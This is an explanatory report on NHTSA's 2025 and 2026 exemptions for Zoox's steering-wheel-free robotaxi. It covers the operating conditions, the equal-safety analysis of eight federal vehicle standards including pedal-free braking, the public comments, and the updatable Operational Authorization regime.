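- **Weather.** They could not run in heavy rain, snow, thick fog, winds above 25 mph or on flooded or icy roads.
- **Fleet size.** Zoox could operate no more than 50 at once until it had reported on a full month of driving, supplied further data and met with NHTSA.
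- **Passengers.** Children under 8 could not ride, and anyone under 18 needed an adult companion.
- **Incidents.** Zoox had to report a crash or injury within one business day. It had five business days to report lesser events, such as a traffic citation or a vehicle stuck in a lane for more than two minutes.

NHTSA also required a trained remote assistant, whom Zoox calls a "TeleGuidance tactician", to be on duty whenever the robotaxis were running, paying attention and ready to make any of them stop or pull over. Remote assistants could advise the driving system, but Zoox could drive a vehicle remotely only for short tasks such as recovering or repositioning it. Field staff had to be available to go to any vehicle and move it out of danger.

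In its monthly reports, Zoox had to list each time someone gave a vehicle unplanned guidance, each unplanned shutdown of the driving system, and each loss of contact with the operations center lasting more than 15 seconds. It had to keep video of these events for at least four months.

NHTSA barred paid service, which was probably the most expensive condition for Zoox. The company had agreed in its request not to charge customers fares through its app, but it had also argued that section 30114 does not expressly prohibit commercial activity. It cited a 1995 letter in which NHTSA said the section placed no limits on the agency's power to grant exemptions. In January 2025, NHTSA had also suggested that it might allow some commercial operations if they did not undermine the purpose of an exemption.

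The demonstration exemption was due to expire on 4 August 2026. Within 15 days of its end, Zoox would have to prove that it had exported or destroyed the vehicles or would keep them off public roads. The company therefore had a year to obtain longer-lasting permission, and the commercial exemption took effect four days before the demonstration exemption was due to expire.

### Free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco

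Zoox opened its service to the public in Las Vegas on 10 September 2025, five weeks after the grant. It had tested in the city for two years and carried employees there first, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*. Insurance Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Launch Robotaxi Rides to Public in Las Vegas* (2025) described the launch as the first US public service in a purpose-built robotaxi with no driver controls.

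The service was small at first. Passengers ordered a vehicle through an app but could travel only between set locations, where Zoox had staff to help them. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox launches its Las Vegas robotaxi service* (2025) listed five locations: Resorts World, Topgolf, New York-New York, Luxor and Area 15. Even so, the service went beyond Zoox's June statement to NHTSA that it would serve "a select, invited group of prospective riders".

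Zoox then opened its San Francisco service in stages. GrowSF's *Zoox Launches Select Passenger Rides in San Francisco* (2025) reported that by October 2025 friends and relatives of Zoox employees could ride in parts of three neighborhoods, SoMa, the Mission and the Design District. On 18 November the company began admitting the public from a waitlist through a program called Zoox Explorers. Insurance Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Launches Robotaxi Rides in San Francisco* (2025) noted that admission depended on where people were and how quickly Zoox added vehicles. Unlike the first customers in Las Vegas, these riders could enter any street address within the service area, according to The Robot Report.

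Zoox then had about 50 robotaxis across the two cities, TechCrunch reported in *Zoox to begin offering robotaxi rides to public in San Francisco*. The company would not disclose how many people it was admitting or how many were on the waitlist, so it is hard to judge how much the public was using the demonstration service. Zoox hoped to end the waitlist during 2026.

Zoox had expected to offer free rides in Las Vegas for a few months, but they stayed free for about eleven, until the company began charging in the week of 12 August 2026. By then its vehicles had driven 3 million miles, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). San Francisco was among the cities where Zoox planned to introduce paid rides but had not yet done so.

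## The 2026 commercial exemption and the finding of equal safety

On 22 August 2025, Zoox applied to NHTSA for permission to run its robotaxis as a business, which the demonstration exemption forbade. It requested the longest period and the largest fleet that the law allows for an exemption based on equal safety, and NHTSA granted both. The agency first had to decide whether a car without a brake pedal, mirrors or wipers is as safe as a car that has them, and whether the skill of the driving software counts in that comparison.

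### From application to decision

NHTSA first gave official notice of the application on 25 September, in the two-page *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025). Zoox had supported its safety argument with nine appendices, but the agency wanted more information about the vehicle's design, driving system and operations, which the company supplied in writing on 15 January 2026. The docket list that NHTSA (2026) published with the grant also includes documents dated 28 January, among them the owner's manual, an airbag label and several guides for emergency services, including a rescue sheet and training material for first responders. Zoox claimed confidentiality for parts of its submissions, so the public docket holds redacted versions.

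NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it was seeking comments, and published the request in the Federal Register the next day. At a forum on 10 March, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the step "a major milestone" toward getting fleets of unconventional vehicles to market faster, Claims Journal (2026) reported. In the notice, however, NHTSA said it had not yet decided the merits, and invited views on the application and on the terms it should attach to any exemption. The public had until 10 April to respond.

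NHTSA approved the exemption on 29 July, 110 days after the comment period closed. The decision takes up 14 pages of the Federal Register for 31 July 2026 (91 FR 48494, document number 2026-15485). Approval came eleven months after Zoox applied, which was quick compared with the years General Motors had waited without getting an exemption. NHTSA had a head start with Zoox because it had already investigated the same design.

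### The eight standards

The exemption covers only parts of the eight standards, so Zoox still cannot fit dim tail lamps or leave out the seat belts.

The equal-safety test applies to the vehicle as a whole. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison told Reuters, in an interview published by Carrier Management (2026), that Zoox's systems clearly exceed what the standards would require of a compliant vehicle. For each standard, the argument for equal safety depends largely on whom the missing equipment would have served. In its 2020 Nuro decision, NHTSA accepted that leaving out a part only a driver would use does not reduce safety. Much of that reasoning applies to Zoox, although Zoox has passengers to protect. The last column below gives the equal-safety argument that follows from that precedent and Zoox's design, not NHTSA's own wording.

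| Standard | What it requires | Zoox's vehicle | Argument for equal safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 103, windshield defrosting and defogging | A system that clears frost and mist from the glass a driver looks through | Has no defogger | Nobody on board steers by looking through the windshield |
| No. 104, windshield wiping and washing | Power-driven wipers with at least two speeds, and a washer | Has no wipers | The driving system uses sensors, which windshield wipers would not clean |
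| No. 108, lamps | Lamps and reflectors, and controls with which a driver operates some of them | Has no driver's controls; software operates the lamps | Other road users still see the same signals |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors, and a camera image of the area behind the car | Has no mirrors; sensors cover every direction | The sensors see more than a driver could in mirrors |
| No. 135, light vehicle brakes | A foot control for the main brakes, and limits on stopping distance | Has no pedal; software applies the brakes | The car can stop within the same distances |
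| No. 201, interior impact | Surfaces that soften a blow to the head, and energy-absorbing sun visors | Probably has no sun visors | Visors mainly keep the sun out of a driver's eyes |
| No. 205, glazing | Approved types of glass, with the strictest rules for windshields | Has windshields of another type | Optical quality matters less without a driver, but passengers still need protection |
| No. 208, crash protection | Seat belts, airbags, crash-test results and warning labels | Has airbags for all riders, but probably no visor to carry the airbag warning | The warning can go somewhere else |

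Standards 103, 104 and 111 all exist to help a person see. In No. 104, NHTSA defines three areas of the windshield by where a driver's eyes would be, and requires the wipers to sweep 80, 94 and 99 percent of them. These requirements don't help a computer, and the letter from Zoox's general counsel (2022) listed what the vehicle uses instead: ordinary and infrared cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Their fields of view overlap all the way around the car, while a mirror shows a driver one strip of the road at a time, and only when the driver looks.

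Rain and frost can still block a sensor's view, just as they can a driver's. No. 104 sets no performance requirement for keeping cameras or lidar units clean. NHTSA can address this only through the exemption's operating terms, which keep the vehicles off the road in adverse weather. A conventional car with working wipers may legally drive in a downpour, so the finding of equal safety on this standard depends partly on keeping Zoox's car off the road when wipers matter most.

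The exemption from No. 108 probably concerns controls rather than lights. In its 2022 special order, NHTSA asked Zoox whether the vehicle had a turn signal that cancels when the steering wheel turns back, as section S9.1.1 of the standard requires. A car without a steering wheel cannot have one. Pedestrians and other drivers see only the lamp, and they need the software to signal at the right moment. A self-cancelling mechanism does not guarantee that even in an ordinary car.

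The exemptions from the standards on "interior impact" (No. 201) and "crash protection" (No. 208) probably concern only sun visors and the placement of a warning label, so passengers would keep their belts and airbags. In its July announcement, NHTSA said the changes it plans to make to the two standards concern "sun visors and warning labels". No. 208 requires an airbag warning on the sun visor, and a car without visors has nowhere to put it. Zoox filed an airbag label in January 2026, which fits this explanation. Zoox says it developed a horseshoe-shaped airbag to protect every rider in a cabin where the seats face each other.

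The glass exemption is the hardest of the eight to explain by the absence of a driver. A windshield must let in at least 70 percent of the light so that the driver can see, and it must resist penetration to protect everyone in the car. In practice this means laminated glass, which has a plastic layer that holds the pieces together if it breaks. NHTSA's inspectors found in 2024 that Zoox's windshields were not of the required type. The reasoning applied to Nuro's vehicle, which carried no people, does not settle whether that is acceptable with four people inside.

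Zoox could also point out that its seats face inward, so no passenger looks out through a windshield just in front of them as a driver does. Airbags may also keep people away from the glass. Because the statute compares overall safety, the company could in principle concede a small loss of safety from the glazing and offset it with better protection elsewhere. In 2022 it said the vehicle had more than 100 new safety features, although that count doesn't measure how much injury they prevent. No. 205 is also the only one of the eight standards missing from the list of planned revisions in NHTSA's July announcement, which may mean that the agency doesn't see the glazing requirement as a leftover from human driving.

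### Braking without a pedal

The brake standard was central to Zoox's dispute with NHTSA from 2022 to 2025, and it is the best example of how a car can fail a rule while serving the rule's purpose. Standard No. 135 requires a foot control for the service brakes, the main brakes used in normal driving. It also requires a separate hand or foot control for the parking brake and a lamp that warns the driver of certain faults. Zoox's vehicle has no foot control for its brakes, so it fails the first requirement no matter how well it stops.

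Most of the rest of the standard concerns stopping distance. In the basic test, a driver warms the brakes to between 65 and 100 °C and brings the car to 100 km/h (62 mph) on a dry, level surface with good grip. The driver then presses the pedal with a force between 65 and 500 newtons (about 15 to 112 pounds) and stops as quickly as possible. The driver makes six stops with the car fully loaded and six more with a light load. Zoox (2025) gave its vehicle's fully loaded weight as 3,000 kg in its request for a demonstration exemption. The car must stop within 70 meters (230 feet) and stay in its lane.

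That limit comes from a formula in which *S* is the stopping distance in meters and *V* the starting speed in km/h:

S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

The first term allows for the time the brakes need to take hold. It equals the distance the car covers in 0.36 seconds at its starting speed. The second term is the distance the car then needs to stop if it slows at a steady 6.4 meters per second squared, about two-thirds of the acceleration due to gravity. At 100 km/h, the terms are 10 and 60 meters.

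In other tests, with part of the hydraulic system disabled or the power assistance gone, the car must stop from the same speed within 168 meters. The parking brake must hold the loaded car on a 20 percent slope for five minutes, facing uphill or downhill. A high-speed test applies only to cars that can exceed 125 km/h (about 78 mph), so it does not apply to Zoox's vehicle, which has a top speed of 75 mph.

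The distance limits do not depend on how the braking starts. Tires, brakes, weight and road surface determine how far a car travels once the brakes are on. In the test, the driver uses the pedal only to command braking, and the cap of 500 newtons ensures that a person of ordinary strength can do so. A manufacturer can therefore replace the foot with an electronic command for maximum braking and keep the load, brake temperature, speed and road the same. The manufacturer then measures how far the car travels between the command and the stop. If the distance is 70 meters or less, the car meets the stopping distance that the standard requires of a car with a pedal.

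Zoox probably worked in roughly this way when it certified the vehicle in 2022. It wrote its own procedure for applying the controls for three standards, very likely including the brake standard. The company claimed that its independent braking and active suspension gave better grip and "shorter stopping distances". For the Bolt, General Motors had instead proposed fitting pedals to special test cars. GM could then have followed NHTSA's procedure exactly, but the test cars would have differed slightly from those it put on the road. Using an electronic command seems the better compromise because, although it changes the procedure slightly, it tests the vehicle passengers will ride in.

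A brake failure tests a car without a pedal more seriously than an ordinary stop does. If the power assistance fails in a conventional car, the driver can still force fluid to the brakes by pushing hard on the pedal, and the 168-meter limit on stopping distance allows for the weaker braking. Nobody can do this in Zoox's vehicle, so to be equally safe it needs a second way to send the command to the brakes and a second source of power to apply them. Zoox told NHTSA in 2022 that it had built in enough redundancy for the vehicle to keep operating safely when certain systems are unavailable. NHTSA could check such a claim by disabling one system and measuring whether the car still stops within 168 meters.

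All these tests measure from the moment the driver applies the brake, so they leave out the time the driver took to notice the danger. A car at 100 km/h covers almost 28 meters each second, so a driver who reacts two and a half seconds late travels about the whole permitted stopping distance before braking. Software that monitors the road continuously could save much of that distance, but if it fails to recognize a person in the road, the car could hit them at full speed even with excellent brakes. Neither Standard No. 135 nor any of the other seven standards tests whether the software stays attentive or recognizes people.

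### The driving software and the limits of NHTSA's authority

NHTSA addressed this gap in the grant. It noted that "there are no performance requirements" for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver, and that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides whether to grant an exemption. Axios quoted the passage in *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* and called it the most interesting part of the ruling. Axios interpreted it to mean that an exemption decision must depend on the vehicle's performance, such as whether it stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal, and not on the overall safety of the self-driving technology.

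The statute requires the exempted vehicle to be "at least equal" to one that meets every standard. No standard sets a minimum level of driving skill for software, so a compliant vehicle, such as a converted robotaxi, may legally have software of any quality that is not defective. NHTSA cannot require more than equality, and it has no minimum figure for driving skill to apply to Zoox because the compliant vehicle does not have to meet one.

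This has the merit of treating Zoox like its competitors with converted cars, but there is a good argument against it. Congress wrote "overall safety level", and it is hard to see how anyone can judge the overall safety of a car that only software will ever drive without judging the software. It makes sense to leave out the driver when judging an ordinary car, but in Zoox's vehicle the driver is part of the product. According to Claims Journal, Zoox also promised in its petition that its vehicle would be at least as safe as human-driven vehicles, which is a claim about driving and much harder to prove than equivalence to a compliant vehicle.

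NHTSA had seemed to expect the harder comparison in its 2019 notice on General Motors' petition, and in the Nuro decision it left open whether driving skill might count for a vehicle that needed many more exemptions. Zoox's vehicle was such a case, with parts of eight standards at issue, compared with three provisions of one standard for Nuro's. The 2026 statement seems like a retreat from the earlier position, and a convenient one, because the agency had no agreed way to measure how well software drives.

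Zoox described the automated driving system's capabilities in its application, and NHTSA asked for more information about the system. Because there was no required level of performance, NHTSA could use the answers to inform its judgment and its choice of terms, but not to pass or fail the system. Morrison treated the driving system as a separate matter in his Reuters interview. He said that the vehicle's systems exceed the equivalent requirements, then added that NHTSA still wanted "to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately".

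The finding of equal safety therefore means that, in NHTSA's judgment, the missing equipment does not make the vehicle as a whole less safe than a compliant one. It does not establish that Zoox's software crashes less often than a human driver, or how it behaves around a fire engine. In July 2026, the month of the grant, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles to update software that might not detect heavy smoke. A car with a pedal, two mirrors and perfect wipers could have had the same fault. It could also have had the other failures that Carrier Management's report listed for the robotaxi industry, such as driving around stopped school buses, entering construction zones and stopping dead at busy intersections.

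In *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, the law firm Baker Donelson described the exemption as part of a shift from prescriptive design rules toward "demonstrated performance and safety equivalency". It compared the exemption to the BUILD 250 Act, a draft bill that a House committee released in May 2026. The bill would require the maker of an automated commercial vehicle to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. The safety case would have to cover the software, its testing, how the system responds to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and how it brings the vehicle to a safe stop.

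The comparison is too generous to the exemption. Baker Donelson is right about the direction of policy in that Zoox had to demonstrate performance instead of fitting a prescribed part. But the bill would require the manufacturer to prove the quality of the driving, while NHTSA said it had no performance requirement for driving quality. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft, was more accurate when he told Axios that the system's performance "is not a central consideration of meeting the standards".

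To try to fill the gap, NHTSA is putting $5 million into a three-year project to gather data and speed up work on performance standards for automated vehicles. Its partner is SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, which brings companies together on technical standards. Morrison expects the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration. Zoox's exemption runs out in July 2028, so the company could carry paying passengers for the full two years before NHTSA has a test for its driving.

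### The public-interest finding

NHTSA also had to find that the exemption was consistent with the public interest, which allows the agency to consider benefits unrelated to equipment such as brakes or mirrors.

Zoox had already made that kind of argument in its 2022 letter, which linked the vehicle to the Department of Transportation's priorities under the Biden administration: safety, climate, innovation and equity. Zoox said a shared electric fleet would reduce congestion and pollution and extend mobility to everyone. In the July 2026 announcement, Morrison instead spoke of removing "unnecessary barriers to innovation" and keeping the United States ahead in the technology. The vehicle had hardly changed between the two administrations, which shows how freely each government can interpret "the public interest" to fit its own priorities.

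Another benefit, and probably the most persuasive one, is information. According to Baker Donelson, NHTSA said the purpose of the exemption's reporting conditions was to collect the data it needs for a national standard on automated vehicles. The agency cannot easily write performance rules without knowing how these vehicles behave in ordinary service, and a limited fleet under close supervision is one way to find out. The terms of the exemption are so important because passengers and other road users face risk from the vehicles while the agency is still learning.

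NHTSA had explained the legal basis for those terms in its March notice. The statute lets it grant an exemption on terms it considers appropriate, and the agency said this includes terms that "would ensure that the exemption is in the public interest" and let it oversee the vehicles' operation. NHTSA could not require better driving as a condition of the exemption, but it could restrict where and when the software drives, require reports on what it does, and stop the fleet. Morrison told Reuters that the agency could also withdraw the exemption if serious safety problems appeared.

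If NHTSA may not require more than equal safety when it grants an exemption, a company could object that a strict operating condition in effect does require more. Converted robotaxis do not have to accept federal limits on driving in bad weather or file monthly reports as a condition of being on the road. NHTSA's best answer is that Congress gave it broad power to set terms in separate statutory language, and that a condition on operation is different from a required level of performance. Zoox had little reason to press the objection, since it had asked for the exemption and wanted to start charging fares.

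### Comments for and against

The 120 public comments came from trade associations, unions, disability advocates and others. The most detailed union opposition came from the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions whose members include bus drivers and other transit workers. It urged NHTSA to reject the application entirely and endorsed separate comments from three of its affiliates: the Transport Workers Union, the transportation division of SMART and the Service Employees International Union.

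The federation objected mainly to "governing by exemption". It quoted NHTSA's own guidance, which states that exemptions are not "a device to excuse non-compliance" merely because a standard is inconvenient or does not suit the manufacturer's preferred design. The guidance also suggests that a company with a radically different vehicle might do better to petition for a new rule. The federation argued that if NHTSA granted Zoox's request, similar petitions would follow and the terms of this exemption would become the industry standard without the safeguards of formal rulemaking.

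This may well prove right as a prediction, but it is weaker as a legal objection because the equal-safety ground exists for vehicles that depart from the standards by design, as long as they are safe enough overall. The federation also described the test as equality with "the safety level of the standard", which is the wording of the separate ground for new safety features. NHTSA was already proposing changes to several of the same standards, so it did not treat exemptions and rulemaking as alternatives.

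On safety, the federation made three complaints:

- **Escape.** Without driver controls, passengers might have no clear way out after a crash or system failure.
- **Operating limits.** Zoox had given too little detail about the places, weather and traffic in which the vehicle could safely drive.
- **Hacking.** Reliance on software, data links and remote staff gave outsiders new ways to interfere with the vehicle.

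The first complaint combines two problems. A steering wheel does not help anyone open a door, and the exemption does not change No. 206, the standard on door locks and latches. But Zoox's passengers have no manual controls to move a stalled car off a railway crossing or away from a fire. The rescue sheet and emergency guide that Zoox filed in January cover what happens when help arrives, so a passenger in a stalled vehicle still depends on the software, on Zoox's staff or on getting out.

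The federation said the hacking risks exceeded those of "non-exempt, human-operated vehicles". This is plausible if the comparison is with an ordinary car and driver, but removing the pedal makes little difference if it is with a converted robotaxi that has the same software and data links. NHTSA's statement that it cannot demand higher performance from the driving system favors the second comparison and leaves most of the federation's case about software outside the equal-safety test.

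Supporters mostly argued that the vehicle would bring benefits. The American Council of the Blind (2026) wrote that lack of transport is among the greatest barriers to work, education and health care for people who cannot drive. Some of its members had tried the vehicle and advised Zoox on how to make it work for them. This is a strong public-interest argument, because a car that needs no steering wheel would help blind passengers a great deal, and they gain nothing from having the wheel. But it is not evidence that the vehicle is as safe as a compliant one, and the council did not claim that it was.

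Industry groups wanted the exemption to set a precedent, which the unions feared. Petricone and Negatu (2026), writing for the Consumer Technology Association, said the decision would matter more broadly as other manufacturers introduce purpose-built vehicles, and urged NHTSA to keep using its exemption power while it modernizes the standards. The R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, supported the petition, arguing that the existing standards assume a human driver. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, favored controlled deployment under defined conditions. Crenshaw's *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the vehicle meets or exceeds the performance requirements and that approval would help the country keep its lead in the industry.

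Of these claims, only the one about performance bears directly on the equal-safety test, and NHTSA reached the same conclusion. The others concern the public interest. The Consumer Technology Association also argued that automated vehicles make roads safer by reducing crashes caused by human error. That may be true of a good driving system, but NHTSA has no required measure for that kind of claim.

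Criticism continued after the grant. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" in favor of mass deployment, with "no evidence yet that they're safe". Duffy praised the project before the comment period began, which lends some support to her first charge. The finding of equal safety does not address her second charge, which was about how the vehicles drive, because the finding concerns their equipment.

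The unions failed to stop the exemption but got much of what they had asked for as a fallback. If NHTSA granted it, the federation wanted Zoox to keep operational control of its vehicles, the agency to approve any change in operating limits, and the company to report malfunctions and human interventions. Under the exemption, Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, the Operational Authorizations give NHTSA control over the operating limits, and the company must file monthly reports that cover events such as the driving system disengaging.

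## The conditions attached to the exemption

The operating restrictions on Zoox's robotaxis are in the Operational Authorization, a document that is separate from the exemption and that NHTSA can rewrite by letter. The exemption, which took effect on 31 July 2026, therefore leaves NHTSA to decide over time much of what the vehicles may do before 2028.

### The grant notice and the Operational Authorization

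The grant notice in the Federal Register contains the lasting terms. One of them, which NHTSA calls an "enhanced oversight condition", makes the exempted vehicles subject to whichever Operational Authorization is in force at the time. The authorization contains the day-to-day rules, such as where the vehicles may go. Under NHTSA's interim guidance for applicants, the agency issues the first authorization with the grant notice so that a company can start building and deploying vehicles at once.

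| | Grant notice | Operational Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Main content | The exempted parts of the standards, the dates and the oversight condition | Operating locations, vehicle capabilities and other operating terms |
| Where NHTSA publishes it | Federal Register | Public docket for the application |
| Who can ask for a change | Any interested person, by petition | The manufacturer |
| How NHTSA makes a change | A finding on legal grounds and a Federal Register notice | A modified authorization |
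| How long it binds a vehicle | For the vehicle's life | Until NHTSA replaces it |

According to Baker Donelson, NHTSA can end or change the exemption only on limited legal grounds, but it can modify, suspend or revoke the separate authorization at its discretion. If NHTSA revoked only the authorization, Zoox would presumably keep the exemption but be unable to use its fleet.

The government can change Zoox's terms at short notice, which is a real disadvantage for a company deciding whether to build thousands of vehicles. Nuro's 2020 conditions were detailed, but they did not change. In return for less certainty, Zoox can expand without applying for a new exemption each time its software improves.

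### Why NHTSA gave up fixed terms

NHTSA (2025) announced the new design in a letter of 13 June 2025, ten weeks before Zoox applied. The agency admitted it had been taking too long over automated vehicles and partly blamed its habit of applying "a static set of conditions to a dynamic technology". With terms it could update, it expected to decide most applications "within months rather than years".

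NHTSA would find it hard to set one speed limit for the life of the vehicle. Zoox's demonstration exemption capped the vehicle at 45 mph, but it can reach 75. A permanent 45 mph limit would keep it off freeways even if the software improved enough to drive on them. A limit of 75 would allow it onto freeways before the agency had seen evidence that it could drive safely there. NHTSA could write a schedule of future stages with a test for each, but it would then have to predict how the software will develop and ask the applicant more questions about every stage.

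NHTSA said in its Federal Register notice of 31 July 2026 that it had seldom attached terms to commercial exemptions, and that when it did, it wrote a single set to last as long as the vehicles. That works for a car whose design is finished when it leaves the factory, but a robotaxi service may begin with a few slow vehicles in one district and later include, in the agency's words, "entirely different capabilities". Under the new approach, NHTSA can focus its first review on what the vehicle does now.

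NHTSA took the idea from its demonstration exemptions, which it grants and supervises by letter, and which it says have "proven effective". The evidence for that is limited, because the program's 460 or so imported vehicles were spread over more than 40 applicants, while Zoox alone may add up to 5,000 in two years. Supervising a few test shuttles by letter is a much smaller job than supervising a taxi company in several cities, and nobody yet knows whether the agency has the staff for the larger job.

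The exemption process is not yet fully as fast as promised. Zoox's eleven months still count as "months", but NHTSA already knew the vehicle, so an application from a company new to the agency will be a better test of the process's speed.

NHTSA's guidance says it will use updatable terms for any commercial exemption where they seem appropriate, not only for robotaxis. Before granting an exemption, NHTSA discusses the terms with the applicant but not with other interested parties. It aims for conditions that put safety first "while not unduly burdening the applicant".

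### Staff, weather and passengers

Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, according to Baker Donelson. Carrier Management reported that all remote operators must be in the United States. One advantage is that federal investigators can easily reach the people who were on duty when something went wrong.

"Available" is vague, which will matter more as the fleet grows. A handful of assistants can support a hundred robotaxis that each need help once or twice a day, but if a power cut knocks out traffic lights across half a city, dozens of vehicles may need help in the same minute. NHTSA's guidance suggests that applicants describe their training, incident procedures and ratio of on-duty assistants to vehicles, so the agency has at least considered the problem. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (TTD), the union federation that opposed the exemption, wanted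 NHTSA to go further and require reports on Zoox's safety workforce. Baker Donelson's list of the main conditions includes no such requirement.

The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather. This condition partly substitutes for the wipers and defoggers on an ordinary car, so it matters how precisely NHTSA defines "adverse". The agency's 2025 demonstration letter used thresholds such as winds above 25 mph, which an inspector can check against a weather station's records. A general ban on "adverse" weather would leave Zoox to decide which conditions qualify. TTD was addressing this kind of gap when it called for "clearly defined and enforceable" limits on operation.

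Children under eight may not ride alone. The demonstration terms barred them from the vehicles altogether, so the new rule is looser, as a taxi service needs it to be if it wants families as customers. The condition would still let a nine-year-old ride alone, with no adult to check the seat belt or lead the way out after a breakdown. State regulators or Zoox may set a higher age.

The operating areas must appear on published maps. Most riders can already see these areas in the app, but the maps also let a fire chief or a school check whether to expect the vehicles on a particular street. Outsiders can also use them to check compliance, since a photograph of a Zoox robotaxi carrying passengers outside the mapped area is evidence of a possible violation.

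Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public. The other conditions would be hard to enforce on private owners, who have no operations center, remote assistants or staff watching the weather. The rule also means that NHTSA can change a term by writing only to Zoox, which can apply the change to every vehicle it runs.

### Reports and the order to stop

Zoox must tell NHTSA about important software and hardware releases. A software update can change overnight how every robotaxi in the fleet drives, so what NHTSA knows from reviewing an earlier version may soon be out of date. Baker Donelson describes this as a disclosure duty, which suggests that the company does not need approval for each release. Zoox would need a modified authorization for software meant to operate the vehicles beyond their existing limits, such as in heavier rain.

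Zoox must also report every month on operational events, including disengagements of the driving system, lane departures and citations for moving violations. In a test car with a safety driver, the human takes the wheel after a disengagement and the trip continues. Nobody on board Zoox's vehicle can take over, so when the system stops driving, the vehicle will normally have to stop too, possibly in a traffic lane, until the company resolves the problem. Zoox must also report inappropriate stops on roads, according to Carrier Management.

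A rise in disengagements may mean that the software has got worse, or only that the fleet has grown or moved to harder streets, so NHTSA would have to compare disengagements with the miles driven. The number of citations depends partly on whether police officers choose to ticket a car with no driver. Lane departures are probably more useful, because the vehicle's sensors can record them even if no one complains.

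After a crash or another serious incident, Zoox has to send NHTSA a separate report with crash data, video and any police report. Baker Donelson describes the deadlines only as "specified windows". NHTSA gave Nuro 24 hours to report a crash in 2020 and gave Zoox one business day under the demonstration exemption, so the deadline for the first report is probably about as short. Zoox must also file reports under the general order on crashes that applies to all automated vehicles, exempt or not.

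NHTSA's strongest power is to order Zoox to take its whole fleet off the road if the agency identifies an imminent safety risk. Zoox has to carry out the order itself, so Baker Donelson's term for this power, a "kill switch", may be misleading. A fleet-wide order makes sense because all of Zoox's robotaxis run the same software and may share the same fault, whereas one human taxi driver running a red light is no reason to stop the others. The company's smoke recall in July 2026 covered every vehicle it had.

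If a hundred vehicles suddenly stopped wherever they were, they would strand passengers and could block ambulances. The safest way to obey a requirement to stop would usually be to refuse new trips, let passengers out at a sensible place and then park, although a brake fault might not leave time for that. In its guidance, NHTSA asks applicants how their vehicles reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a crash less likely, and what the company does next.

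### A request to enter Miami

Suppose Zoox wants to offer rides in Miami, where heavy rain falls on many summer afternoons. If the current authorization does not cover the city, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. Zoox chooses an area and works out whether its driving system can handle it. It has to look at the types of road, the speed limits, the hours of service, the local weather and anything unusual, such as drawbridges or flooded streets.
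2. Zoox asks NHTSA to modify its authorization. The guidance does not prescribe a form for such requests, but it lists what the agency finds useful in a first application: maps marked with roads and stops, the planned hours, staffing for remote assistance, arrangements with emergency services and whether passengers will pay.
3. NHTSA reviews the request and puts questions to Zoox. The guidance sets no deadline for an answer. The agency could approve the whole area, or begin with a few neighborhoods and a lower speed.
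4. NHTSA issues a modified authorization and places it in the public docket. It does not have to publish a Federal Register notice or invite comments first.
5. Zoox publishes the new map and begins, provided it also has whatever permission Florida and the local authorities require. From then on its monthly reports include Miami.

Miami's rain makes step 2 harder. Under the existing weather terms, Zoox will have to take its vehicles off the road during storms, when many people want a taxi. To keep driving in storms, it must also ask NHTSA to relax those terms and show that its sensors still work with water running down them. NHTSA could admit Zoox to Miami in dry weather first, then decide about rain after a few months of reports. That would have been much harder if the exemption's terms were fixed.

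A company with converted robotaxis could open in Miami, rain included, without asking NHTSA at all.

### After a serious crash

If a Zoox robotaxi hits a cyclist in Las Vegas, the vehicle should stop and stay where it is while a remote assistant talks to the passengers and staff call for help. Firefighters can use the rescue sheet that Zoox filed with its application. Zoox then has to notify NHTSA before the deadline and hand over its data and video.

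After a crash with a cyclist, NHTSA would first want to know whether the cause might affect other vehicles. If the cyclist ran a red light and no driver could have stopped in time, the agency might leave the authorization unchanged. If the software had trouble with cyclists after dark, the agency could end night service or lower the speed limit until Zoox fixed the problem. If the fault could cause another crash at any moment, the agency could order Zoox to stop operating all the vehicles. Zoox would still have to recall them if the fault amounted to a safety defect.

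With a converted robotaxi, NHTSA would have to rely on an ordinary defect investigation, which can take more than a year. Companies often act sooner voluntarily, as Cruise did in 2023 when it stopped its driverless cars nationwide, but by then California had suspended its permits. Under the authorization, NHTSA can impose a restriction while it is still investigating. This is the best argument for terms that can change quickly, which serve safety as much as the industry's convenience.

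### AV STEP

NHTSA had proposed another way to supervise robotaxis on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Under the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP), companies could have volunteered converted cars as well as vehicles that needed an exemption. The program would have had one level for vehicles that relied on a human ready to take over and another for vehicles that did not.

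Much of the Operational Authorization resembles the AV STEP proposal, under which NHTSA would also have set terms for each company, collected regular reports and changed the terms as the service developed. The largest difference is that AV STEP would have required an independent assessor to examine an applicant's safety case and its safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and dealing with hazards. The 2026 guidance only lists the results of "any 3rd party assessments" among the items an applicant may choose to send.

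AV STEP would also have had a stronger legal basis, because NHTSA proposed it as a regulation, with written procedures open to comment before they took effect. The current design relies on one phrase in the statute, which lets the agency grant exemptions on terms it "considers appropriate", and on guidance without the force of law. NHTSA asked for comments on that guidance on 31 July 2026, the day the first exemption under the current design took effect.

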